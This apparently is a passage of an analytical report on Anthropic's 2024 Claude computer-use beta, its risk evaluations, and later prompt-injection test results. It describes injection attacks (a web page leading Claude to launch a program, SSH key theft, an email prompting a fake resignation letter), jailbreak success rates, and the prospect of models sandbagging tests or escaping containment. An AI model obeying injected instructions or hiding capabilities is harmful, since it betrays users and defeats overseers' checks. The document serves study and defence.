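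Mowshowitz also quoted Jeffrey Ladish, an AI security researcher whose team found a serious vulnerability on the first day. It allowed an attacker to steal a user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. Mowshowitz asked whether finding it on day one was good or bad. By Anthropic's reasoning it was good, provided that few users had anything valuable exposed and the discovery led to better defenses. The discovery is weaker evidence for a public beta in particular, because Anthropic could have invited the same team to a closed trial. Ladish said he was concerned about the clear path from Claude 3.5 to agents smarter than people, with access to everyone through the internet. He was not worried about Claude 3.5 itself and did not object to companies releasing such products.

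A developer known as Nearcyan, whom Mowshowitz also quoted, spent eight hours getting Claude to order lunch and concluded that Anthropic did not yet intend people to use the feature seriously. Nearcyan guessed that the company had released it for a mix of competitive, financial and red-teaming reasons. Anthropic weighed the risks of a release it stood to gain from, which is a reason to check its safety argument carefully, though commercial motives do not make the argument wrong.

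### Objections and replies

OpenAI makes a similar case for gradual deployment in *How we think about safety and alignment*. Much of the published criticism is about that document, but most of it also applies to Anthropic's argument.

**Weak models may fail differently from strong ones.** Amodei expected that models at ASL-4 might deliberately do badly on tests to hide their abilities, and might be able to escape any ordinary containment. Observing Claude's simple errors for a year, such as clicking the wrong button, would be poor preparation for that. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz argued that AI progress includes "phase changes", after which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He thought it quite likely that safety methods would fail at about the same time as failures became much more dangerous, since greater ability can cause both.

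The reply is that much of what a company learns is about people and software, which change less than the model does. Scammers' methods and users' habit of granting too much access will still matter when the model is stronger. A rule that an agent must ask before spending money would remain useful even if the agent made fewer mistakes, but a filter tuned to Claude 3.5's typical mistakes would soon be out of date. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how companies adopt AI, similarly concludes that pilot projects make sense when they build abilities that companies can still use with the next model.

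This reply works for scams and ordinary accidents. It is much weaker for a model that conceals what it is doing, which might be the sort of case that does the most harm later. Stronger models might also arrive soon. Amodei said in November 2024 that he would not be surprised if Anthropic reached ASL-3 the next year. If it did, the stronger models would be similar to the weak one, which would help lessons carry over, but there would be little time to learn them.

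**The harms fall on people who did not consent.** Developers who joined the beta could have read the warnings, but the target of a scam run through Claude had not agreed to anything. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, people can avoid some harms by not buying the product, but not those caused by other people's use of it. The developer does not bear all of those harms and tends to be more optimistic about them than the public is. The worked example hides this problem because it adds up all the harms without separating them by who bears them.

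A defender of early release can answer that if stronger models will get computer use anyway, a late release also harms people who never agreed to it, and harms them more. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers late release, but it does not show that a public beta is better than a closed trial, which exposes fewer outsiders. The developer also still has a duty to watch for harm to outsiders and report it, since user feedback does not come from them.

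**The argument can justify almost any release.** Today's model is always weaker than the one expected next year, so a company can always say that it is better to release now. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, makes a related complaint. Its author, who is giving personal views, objects to treating uncertainty as a reason to go ahead and learn along the way, and says that a company building something it thinks could kill everyone has to show that it won't. The stakes in October 2024 were far lower, but a company could use the same reasoning for each later release, even once the stakes were that high.

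Anthropic partly answered this objection in its post, where it said that the time was right "while models still only need AI Safety Level 2 safeguards". That is a fixed condition that a later model can fail to meet. In the press statement, it said only that current models are "more limited" and "relatively safer", which will be true of every model as long as models keep improving. Anthropic can also point to a release it delayed. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties.

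Mowshowitz supported gradual deployment at the time, with proper precautions, but wrote that it works well only when a developer also uses it to learn when to stop. Anthropic said it would keep evaluating and improving its safeguards during the beta, but it did not name any result that would make it withdraw computer use or narrow access to it. Without such a criterion, it is hard to tell whether the release was an experiment or an ordinary product launch.

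**Early success may breed complacency.** Gans's model includes the assumption that "no news is good news". Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a technology is harmful, and allows enough use that the harm, if it exists, has a 50% chance of showing up. If nothing bad happens, the regulator's estimate should fall to about 18%. But if only stronger models can cause the harm, a year without incidents from a weak model is no evidence about it, and the estimate should stay at 30%. People are likely to become less cautious anyway. If false confidence led to 10% more incidents later, early release in the worked example would cost 2,300, which is worse than waiting.

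Mowshowitz made the same point about exponential progress, arguing that anyone who waits for visible effects to avoid responding "too early" will respond too late. His example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. He wrote that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, and that a cautious rollout had tested them while OpenAI could still stop. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, likewise accused the company of rewriting that history, according to Fortune (2025).

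A similar shift in attitude has happened at Anthropic, though not necessarily for bad reasons. Feedbagel's *How Anthropic contains Claude's expanding access across its products*, a summary of a post by the company, quotes it as writing that a year earlier it would have "rejected out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That access is now routine. Anthropic credits better safeguards and training with making failures less likely, but each failure could now do more damage.

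Too much caution can also be dangerous. Amodei told Fridman that it is "dangerous to cry wolf", because people who see heavy restrictions on an obviously harmless model may stop listening to warnings. A public beta can make people more alert, as Mowshowitz hoped, or less alert, depending partly on whether the company publishes its failures as readily as its improvements.

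## The risk assessment behind the release

Anthropic's case for an early release depended on its judgment that the upgraded Sonnet needed only ASL-2 safeguards. The company tested the model for dangerous knowledge and skills, then considered whether computer use would make those skills more dangerous than they appeared in testing. For the catastrophic risks the RSP covers, Anthropic published its reasoning about computer use but no test results.

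### What Anthropic measured

The tests covered three areas. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Anthropic ran automated tests of the model's knowledge and assessed whether it helped non-experts do better at related tasks. For cyberattacks, it used capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a target system and finding a hidden string of text. For autonomy, it gave the model software engineering tasks, such as changing a program so that it passes a set of checks. The RSP's autonomy threshold was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's whole job, and Anthropic treated coding skill as an early sign of that ability.

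The upgraded Sonnet did better than its predecessor in all three areas but did not reach the level that would require ASL-3 safeguards in any of them. Anthropic published no scores for the weapons or hacking tests, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came. It did publish general coding results. The October Sonnet solved 49.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, up from 33.4% for the June version. On Anthropic's internal coding test, the score rose from 64% to 78%. Gains that large in four months make it important to know how far the model was from the ASL-3 threshold.

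Anthropic called its safety evaluations comprehensive, but it also wrote that the new models had not triggered the full evaluation protocol in the RSP. It therefore made the ASL-2 decision through a lighter process.

### How Anthropic reasoned about computer use

Anthropic wrote that it was "confident" its existing tests and threat models (accounts of how a catastrophe might happen) adequately captured the risks of computer use at this level of ability. It called the supporting arguments "preliminary reasoning".

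On CBRN weapons, Anthropic concluded that computer use was unlikely to increase extreme risk significantly unless the model also did well enough on the knowledge and skills tests. Someone trying to make a weapon has to know what to make and how to make it, and being able to operate a computer doesn't make a model much more useful to them if it can't help with that. Anthropic measured the model's knowledge but not how much computer use adds to it.

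Anthropic thought computer use probably added little to what cyberattackers could already do with existing tools. It conceded that the feature might help novices by running attack scripts for them through a graphical interface, but it believed that people who needed this much automation probably lacked the other knowledge required to pose an extreme threat. Testing the model can't confirm this judgment about attackers. The judgment also assumes that the model won't supply the missing knowledge itself, which the capture-the-flag challenges can partly check.

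On autonomy, Anthropic argued that visual computer use was not "on the critical path" to the software engineering skills it was testing. Programming mostly involves text, and a model can read files, edit them and run programs without visual access to a screen. Anthropic concluded that its existing coding tests were enough to rule out ASL-3 autonomy.

In all three arguments, computer use matters less than something Anthropic had already tested, so the feature needed no new tests if the arguments are right. But the existing tests would not reveal an error in any of the arguments, because Anthropic did not report running any of those tests with computer use switched on.

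### The joint US and UK tests

Before the release, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies, also ran separate tests of the model and shared their initial findings with Anthropic. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with three models that were already public: the June version of Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. This gave the institutes a reference point for what the new model might add in the real world.

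The main results for hacking, software and reasoning were:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| UK hacking challenges, technical non-expert level (29 tasks) | 90% | 82% |
| UK hacking challenges, apprentice level (14 tasks) | 36% | 29% |
| US hacking challenges, from public competitions (40 tasks) | 32.5% | 35% |
| US machine learning engineering (9 tasks) | 57% | 48% |
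| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK machine learning | 5% | 0% |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

The figures for the hacking challenges are the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. A technical non-expert is someone like a software engineer with little or no security knowledge, and an apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. The apprentice result means five tasks solved instead of four. On the US challenges, the upgraded Sonnet solved one fewer task than the best comparison model, and US AISI considered the difference smaller than its measurement error. Every model failed the three UK tasks that experts had rated at practitioner level or above.

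UK AISI also gave Sonnet hints to find out where it got stuck. In one apprentice-level task, the testers told it how to attack a website's login system and supplied part of the code, but it still couldn't write a working attack. In another, it found every device on a network and made a correct plan, but failed to carry it out. These failures fit Anthropic's view that the model lacked skill, not access to a mouse and keyboard.

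In the US machine learning tasks, the model had to improve another AI model's accuracy or speed. The scoring scale runs from 0% for the starting version to 100% for the best human result. The upgraded Sonnet's average was higher than the June version's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The biology results come from US AISI alone, because UK AISI did not publish its own. US AISI gave Sonnet 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research from the LAB-Bench benchmark and compared its answers with those of PhD-level experts. Sonnet did much worse than the experts at planning DNA cloning, troubleshooting laboratory procedures and reading scientific figures. It matched them at reading tables and slightly beat them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences when it could run Python code. None of the questions tested knowledge of biological weapons.

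#### The safeguards results

The institutes also tested the model with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Without a jailbreak, 98% of Sonnet's responses to US AISI's harmful requests got the lowest score for helpfulness. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half of the responses scored 4 or 5 out of 5.

UK AISI used a jailbreak it had developed against the June version, without adjusting it for the new one. On a public set of harmful requests, the jailbreak worked on 77.8% of requests in a single attempt and on 97.8% at least once in five attempts. UK AISI also tested Sonnet as an agent on harmful tasks that required several tools, such as a simulated web search. A simple template raised the share of tasks Sonnet complied with from 12.9% to 84.4%. The institutes noted that these weaknesses were consistent with earlier research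 on other public models.

Anthropic's own figures show that the new model was also less likely to refuse in ordinary use. It refused 89.2% of a set of toxic prompts from real conversations, compared with 96.4% for the June version, but its refusals of harmless prompts also fell, from 11.0% to 5.3%.

These results are consistent with the ASL-2 decision, because only ASL-3 safeguards have to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. But if a determined user could get the model to try almost anything, keeping the catastrophic risk low depended on the model being unable to help much with the most dangerous tasks, not on its refusals.

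#### What the joint evaluation left out

In *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a summary from 19 November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI called their findings preliminary and warned readers not to treat them as an indication of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes had tested a narrow set of abilities for a limited time, and they expected users to find ways to get better performance from the model and to bypass its safeguards more thoroughly.

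The joint evaluation did not test computer use. The institutes' agents could type commands into a Linux system, run Python, edit files and, for hacking tasks, take compiled programs apart. The published list of tools includes none for taking screenshots or controlling a mouse. Some tasks involved images or web browsing, but reading a figure from a biology paper is different from operating a program through its windows and buttons. The evaluation is therefore evidence about the model's underlying skills, which Anthropic's reasoning depended on, but not about the new feature.

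### METR's assessment

Anthropic also worked with METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents complete long tasks without human help. Two days after the release, METR's head of research, Beth Barnes, showed preliminary results for the upgraded Sonnet in a talk, *METR Updates & Research Directions* (2024).

METR gave the model problems like those that AI developers work on, such as making code run faster on specialized chips, and compared its scores with about 44 days of work by human experts. When an agent spent eight hours of computing time on one attempt, its progress leveled off while the humans kept improving. METR then split the eight hours into half-hour attempts and kept only the best result. Scores rose a lot, and they rose more for the upgraded Sonnet than for the June version.

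Barnes was unsure which method was fairer. Keeping the best of many attempts works when a task has a clear score and can be restarted without consequences, but most real tasks don't meet those conditions. Many tasks on a live computer can't be restarted that way, because an agent can't take back an email or a payment.

She was fairly relaxed about any model that could not match what a person does in a day, unless it had some extraordinary narrow ability. But when someone asked how METR could know that a model was below a danger threshold and not just badly prompted, she answered, "Basically we can't." METR could correct obvious problems, such as a model submitting its work too early, but could not rule out that a skilled team would get much more from the same model.

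METR also had little power to act on what it found. Barnes said that it worked under confidentiality agreements, had limited access to models, and had no authority to warn people about a problem, although it could increasingly alert government agencies with a legal right to know. She asked other organizations not to assume that METR's work was enough.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessment of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with the date 31 January 2025, more than three months after the release. The list describes the assessment as a partnership with the companies, from which METR takes no payment. Earlier that month, METR had argued publicly that testing before deployment is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released to the public.

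METR's later work gives a rough idea of how capable the upgraded Sonnet was. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) ranks it above both the June Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, in dangerous autonomous abilities. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues also tested it on six real programming problems from METR's own code, and staff graded the solutions as they would a colleague's work. Sonnet solved one problem on every attempt, averaged 0.45 out of 1 on another, and scored zero on the other four. The model was a useful programming assistant but far from able to do an entry-level researcher's whole job.

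METR's tests did not require screen control either. Kwa and colleagues took most of their longer tasks from HCAST, a collection in which an agent can solve every task by typing commands. When asked whether agents trained to use a desktop would change METR's plans, Barnes called this "maybe surprisingly unimportant". She said that a smart enough model should be able to do nearly everything from the command line, and that it would be odd if its biggest handicap were being unable to use a graphical interface.

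### Does a lower barrier add risk?

Anthropic's central premise was that computer use makes a model's skills easier to use without adding to them. For autonomy, the evidence supports this. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed the gains mainly to better reasoning, greater reliability, recovery from mistakes and skill with tools. This rapid improvement on tasks that required no screen control fits Anthropic's claim about the critical path. But because none of the tasks required screen control, the study could not have revealed any extra danger from it.

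The premise is weaker for misuse, because the amount of harm also depends on how many people try. A simple way to write this is:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose that 1,000 people attempt a certain online fraud, 10% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1,000. The total harm is $100,000. If computer use makes the fraud so convenient that 5,000 people try it with the same success rate, the harm rises to $500,000, although the model has learned nothing new. (These numbers are invented.)

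Anthropic's answer for extreme cyberattacks was, in effect, that the newcomers' chance of success is close to zero. That chance would have to be extremely small for the added risk to be negligible. If 4,000 newcomers each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, together they would add about a 0.4% chance of one, which is a lot for a single product feature. Anthropic did not estimate how many people might try or how likely they were to succeed.

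The UK hacking tests are somewhat reassuring. With ten attempts, Sonnet could solve most of the challenges suited to a software engineer without security training, and about a third of the apprentice-level ones. A novice using it might therefore become a somewhat competent beginner, who is still a long way from threatening a power grid. The June version was already nearly as good and had been public for four months.

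It is also unclear whether skill can be separated from access. When US AISI gave Sonnet access to Python for the questions about DNA and protein sequences, its score rose significantly and passed the experts' score. The tool let the model do more with whatever it already knew about sequences. Python made no clear difference on the cloning questions, so the effect depends on the task. But US AISI expected that more tools, including ones with graphical interfaces, would probably improve the biology results further.

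Anthropic based its assessment of the weapons risk from computer use on the results of knowledge and skills tests. If a model does better on those tests with screen control, testing it without the feature understates what users can get from it. In October 2024 the effect was probably small, because Claude still failed at most ordinary computer tasks and would often have struggled with specialist scientific software. A more reliable model would need testing with the feature switched on. Anthropic seems to have expected something like this, since it promised more research on threat models and evaluations as computer use improved.

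Barnes's argument also has a gap, because she was discussing what makes a model dangerous when it acts by itself. A very capable model can find a way to work without mouse control, but a weak model often can't, and neither can a novice who relies on it. Screen control matters most on websites whose owners never meant programs to use them. Signing up for an account or filling in a form takes a person a few minutes, which limits how often anyone can abuse these sites. Anthropic's testers identified mass account creation as a possible misuse, though they considered none of the risks they found imminent.

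Anthropic's premise was reasonable for catastrophic risks in October 2024, mostly because the model was too weak for the exceptions to matter much. That could change quickly, and Anthropic began applying ASL-3 safeguards to a new model the following year. The premise is little reassurance about fraud and spam, because the people behind them often have the skill they need and are limited mainly by time and effort.

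### Catastrophes and everyday harm

The RSP's term "AI Safety Level" could easily mislead readers. An ASL-2 rating means that Anthropic found no signs of catastrophic risk, not that a product is unlikely to help scammers or leak its users' data. The thresholds that determined computer use's safety level did not cover the harms it was most likely to cause in 2024.

Anthropic can fairly reply that it named those harms as its main concern in the companion post and had separate staff testing for abuse under its usage policy. A policy about catastrophes does not have to cover every problem, and mixing common scams with rare disasters could make both harder to manage.

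Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons-related and autonomous abilities, but the company published no comparable threshold for fraud. Such a threshold would be hard to set before anyone has used a product, but Anthropic could have set one for the beta and checked it against what users did.

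## The prompt injection warning and what attack tests have found

Prompt injection was one of the everyday harms that the RSP's thresholds did not cover. On release day, Willison found that Anthropic warned developers about it in a big red "Caution" box in both the documentation and the instructions for the demonstration software. Anthropic wrote there that Claude sometimes "will follow commands found in content even if it conflicts with the user's instructions".

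### Why an agent that reads screens is exposed

A conventional program keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes, so typing "delete all files" into a spreadsheet cell only puts those words in the cell. A language model has no such separation. In the earlier formula for Claude's next action, the user's instruction and the screenshots are inputs to the same function, f. Training can make f much more likely to treat only the user's words as instructions, but it can't guarantee this.

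An agent has to follow many of the instructions on its screen to complete a task, so developers can't solve prompt injection by telling it to ignore them all. A form may require dates in a particular format, and a website may require customers to accept its terms before paying. An agent that ignored such text could not have completed the vendor form in Anthropic's example. Agents therefore have to judge which on-screen instructions belong to the task, and an attacker can write instructions that seem to be part of it.

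Working from screenshots increases an agent's exposure to prompt injection. A screenshot captures any advertisements, comments and chat messages on the screen along with whatever the agent was looking for, and a filter that checks only a page's code will miss words inside an image.

Anthropic says the risk is especially high when an agent can both read private data and act for its user. The same email or web page can hijack any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. If 10,000 agents read an attack that works 0.5% of the time, about 50 of them will carry it out.

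### What the four precautions do

Each of the four precautions that Anthropic recommended in the model card addendum limits a different kind of damage and makes the agent less useful in a different way:

| Precaution | What it prevents | What it costs | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated virtual machine | Malicious software reaching the user's own files and programs | Setup work, and no access to what is on the real computer | Developer |
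| Limited access to sensitive data | Theft of passwords, messages and records | No tasks that need a login or private files | Developer and user |
| Internet access only to required domains | Contact with hostile pages, and sending data to an attacker's site | No open-ended research or shopping | Developer |
| Human in the loop for sensitive tasks | Unwanted payments, emails and deletions | Someone has to watch and respond | User, through a step the developer builds |

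All four precautions have gaps. A virtual machine doesn't protect an email account that the agent is logged in to from inside the machine. A list of permitted domains may include a webmail service, where anyone can send the agent a message. Human confirmation works only while the person pays attention, and someone who has approved forty harmless steps may well approve the next one without reading it.

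These precautions don't depend on the model recognizing an attack. If a machine holds no passwords, a completely fooled agent can't leak any from it. But the precautions limit an agent's usefulness much more for some tasks than for others. Replit's agent could test a half-built app on an isolated machine with no real accounts and be almost as useful. Poccia's request for a hotel in Rome needs the open web, and completing the booking needs personal details and a payment card. Developers therefore had the strongest reason to skip the precautions for the tasks where an attack could do the most harm.

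Anthropic did not supply the computers, so it could not apply any of these measures itself. Instead, it built internal sets of injection attacks and trained both new models on adversarial interactions. However, the addendum defines prompt injection as an attack by a malicious *user*, and it reports that the models improved at recognizing adversarial prompts from users. The addendum doesn't make clear how much of the training covered attacks by outsiders, and Anthropic published no success rate for either kind of attack.

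### The first demonstrations

The security researcher Johann Rehberger soon showed that a short, plainly worded request on a web page was enough to get Claude to download and launch a program. The attack required no technical tricks or knowledge of how Claude worked. Willison added the demonstration to his post as an update.

Rehberger's result and the flaw that Ladish's team found on the first day are good tests of Anthropic's advice. A virtual machine would have confined the downloaded program, and a list of permitted domains would probably have kept Claude off the page. An attacker looking for an SSH key would have found nothing valuable on a machine with no real keys. But the precautions would not have made Claude less likely to follow malicious instructions, and a developer who connected it to an everyday computer had little protection. The two demonstrations show that such attacks were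 possible, but not how often they worked.

### Was a warning enough?

The technology publication The Information reported that prompt injection was the reason OpenAI had not yet released an agent at the start of 2025. Landymore summarizes the report in *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*. Some OpenAI employees were surprised by what they saw as Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude. They felt that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and then done little more than advise developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data. One employee told The Information that an agent with control of a computer encounters more threats as it browses and can do much more damage once an attacker has compromised it.

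The remarks came from unnamed employees of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and also served to explain why OpenAI was late to release an agent. OpenAI launched its own that same month. The employees' technical point is still right, and Anthropic had said much the same in its warning.

There is a good case that the warning was adequate for a developer beta. Users had to write or run code, so they were likely to see the documentation. Anthropic's demonstration software was the easiest way to try the feature, and it was fairly safe because it ran in a container by default. Isolation was also the best defense available, and later test results show that waiting a few months for a more resistant model would not have removed the need for it.

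Anthropic's warning also compares well with OpenAI's 2025 launch of Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. Anyone using Atlas could be exposed to an attack. Willison wrote that his biggest complaint about the launch was the lack of detail on how OpenAI was dealing with prompt injection.

The case is weaker for people who used products that developers built on the beta. They never saw the warning in the red box and depended on the developers to follow its advice. Even for developers, the warning was incomplete because it didn't include a success rate for attacks. A developer who doesn't know whether attacks succeed 1% or 50% of the time can't judge how much usefulness to give up for protection. Anthropic could have published a rate from its internal test sets, with suitable caveats.

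### What Anthropic's later tests measured

In late 2025, Anthropic published attack success rates for later models in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate a web browser. An automated attacker combined techniques known to work and made 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards around the model, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 8.0% against the newer Opus 4.5.

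The safeguards from the extension's original preview lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only slightly, to 7.6%. Improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%. Better safeguards made more difference than a better model in this test, since the older Sonnet 4 had a rate of 2.0% with the improved safeguards, much lower than Opus 4.5's rate with the original ones.

Anthropic reports its tests of each new model in a system card. The card for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, separated results by type of task and showed that screen control, the feature Anthropic had released in 2024, was much harder to defend than programming. According to VentureBeat, an attacker failed in all 200 attempts in a programming environment. When Claude worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th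 attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The often-quoted fall in the success rate of attack attempts, from 31.5% without safeguards to 0.5% with them, comes from the system card for Opus 4.8. Professional red-teamers wrote attacks for 129 web environments, and Anthropic ran each one ten times. A program in each environment checked whether Claude had done what the attacker wanted. Anthropic counted only attacks that the model had encountered, because never opening the hostile page doesn't show that a model can resist the attack. Safeguards also reduced the share of environments where at least one attempt succeeded from 62.8% to 3.9%.

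The safeguards in that test were probes, small detectors that Anthropic trains on a model's internal activity to recognize when the model is reading an injected instruction. Their effectiveness varies by model. In the same test, they only about halved the rate for Sonnet 4.6, from 50.7% to 23.6%.

The table below gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded in Anthropic's browser tests and in its tests of screen control. All the 2026 models had extended thinking switched on.

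| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, late 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Browser, 129 environments | Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% |
| Browser, 129 environments | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Browser, 129 environments | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Browser, 110 environments | Fable 5.1 | 2.6% | 0% |
| Screen control, 14 cases | Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 6.2% |
| Screen control, 14 cases | Opus 4.7 | 0.46% | 0.61% |
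| Screen control, 14 cases | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Screen control, 14 cases | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Screen control, 14 cases | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% |

For Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, the safeguarded browser results used auto mode. Anthropic describes auto mode as combining the probes, which check the model's inputs, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take.

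Safeguards do much less in the screen-control rows than in the browser rows. They reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 by about two percentage points and made no measurable difference for Opus 5 or Fable 5.1, which already had very low rates. The model's own resistance therefore matters more in screen control, and it has not improved steadily. On this test, attacks succeeded about 15 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7. Anthropic had also reduced Opus 4.8's tendency to mistake harmless content for an attack and disrupt legitimate work. It defended a smaller decline in resistance on the programming test as a better trade-off between resistance and false alarms.

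An average rate also hides large differences between situations. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)^k

When the attacker made 200 attempts at each of the 14 screen-control cases, it hijacked Opus 4.8 in only seven of them. If every attempt had the same independent 7.14% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly have produced at least one hijack in each case. Instead, every attempt failed in some cases, and attempts must have succeeded often in others. Users of a product with a 7% average rate have no easy way to know which kind of situation they are in.

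### Why the rates do not form one trend

Anthropic replaced its browser test between the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 results, so the difference in the table doesn't mean that Claude became four or five times as easy to attack. Opus 4.8 had reached nearly zero on the old test, according to Anthropic, so the company hired red-teamers to find new attacks in more complicated environments. The same model scored 31.5% on the new test.

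The strength of the attacker matters just as much. Anthropic tests programming agents with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that learns from its successes and failures. In July 2026, 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. In September, Anthropic published results from a new version of Shade that had trained for longer on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, 90.93% of the new version's attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. With probes, 18.21% still did. Anthropic called the setup highly permissive because the attacker could practice on the test scenarios and make 200 attempts at each. Real attackers rarely get that chance, but anyone who knew only the July figure would have been far too confident in the model.

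Opus 4.8's attack success rate with safeguards was 0.5% in its own system card and 0.08% in the Opus 5 card. Both tests used the same 129 environments, but the later one used auto mode instead of probes alone. The red-teamers also developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, which probably made that model look worse than its successors.

Gray Swan found that some tests of newer models labeled "without thinking" had been run with thinking on. After the correction, the attack success rate for Opus 5 without thinking in screen-control tests was 3.57%, about nine times the 0.39% in its original card.

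In September, Anthropic also began to include in its results the tasks that a filter for dangerous requests passes to an older model. This changed the programming results a great deal. In the test with the stronger Shade, the filter sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so a safeguard against misuse had made the product easier to hijack. The result is encouraging for Fable 5.1, though the filter may also have diverted the most aggressive attacks before they reached it.

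Comparisons within one test are more reliable. In the 129-environment browser test, the hijacking rate was 3.7% for Opus 5, compared with 31.5% for Opus 4.8. But more capable models were not always safer. The rate was 29.7% for Mythos 5, a more powerful model from about the same time, and only 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 did poorly on this test even though, according to Anthropic, it had the best result yet on an outside injection benchmark when it came out.

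### Outside benchmarks

Anthropic ran or commissioned most of these tests. Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which outsiders try to hijack AI agents from many companies, and it turns the most effective attacks into benchmarks. It built one such benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, with UK AISI, now called the UK AI Security Institute. The attacks came from an arena where thousands of expert red-teamers refine their methods, and Gray Swan kept those that worked on several models. On this benchmark, an attacker with 100 attempts had a 9.6% chance of hijacking Opus 4.8 with thinking on, compared with 6.0% for Opus 4.7.

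By mid-2026, Claude models did so well on the benchmark that it could no longer distinguish between them, and Anthropic stopped reporting it. Its replacement has harder tasks and includes screen control. In the first version, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, Anthropic reported these chances of at least one success in 15 attempts:

| Model | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
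| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their additional safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some, so the real gap could be larger. Although Gray Swan ran the benchmark, these figures come from a document in which Anthropic presented its own product.

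A September update added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The attack success rate for Opus 5 rose to 4.8%, another sign of how much the results depend on the test. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0%. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The attacks that still succeeded against Fable 5.1 were mostly in screen control, where an attacker with 15 attempts had a 4.1% chance of success. The chance was 0.3% in programming, and no attack succeeded in tasks that used purpose-built tools.

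Gray Swan also held a one-week contest in which experts attacked live models for prize money without knowing which model it was. This is a harder test because people can change their approach after each failure. Opus 4.8 again ranked between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and ahead of comparable models from other companies.

### Can anyone solve it completely?

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and describes it as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained a language model to attack its browser agent, using reinforcement learning to reward attacks that succeeded. The model could try an attack in a simulator, see how the agent would reason and respond, and revise the attack before settling on it.

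In one attack found this way, a malicious email was already in the user's inbox when the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email and, instead of writing the reply, sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

OpenAI still advised users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it didn't need, to check confirmation requests carefully and to give it narrow instructions. Anthropic had recommended both limited access and human confirmation 14 months earlier. In late 2025, Anthropic agreed that prompt injection was far from solved.

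The following summer, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was more optimistic. It based its headline on the system card, in which no attack got through auto mode in any of the 129 environments. That result is excellent, but it is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. Zero successes in 129 environments is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in environments like these. The red-teamers had also aimed their attacks at Opus 4.7, so the test did not show what someone could do after weeks of studying Opus 5 and auto mode together. In late August, SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) summarized a report of an attack on auto mode in Anthropic's programming tool that worked 80% of the time.

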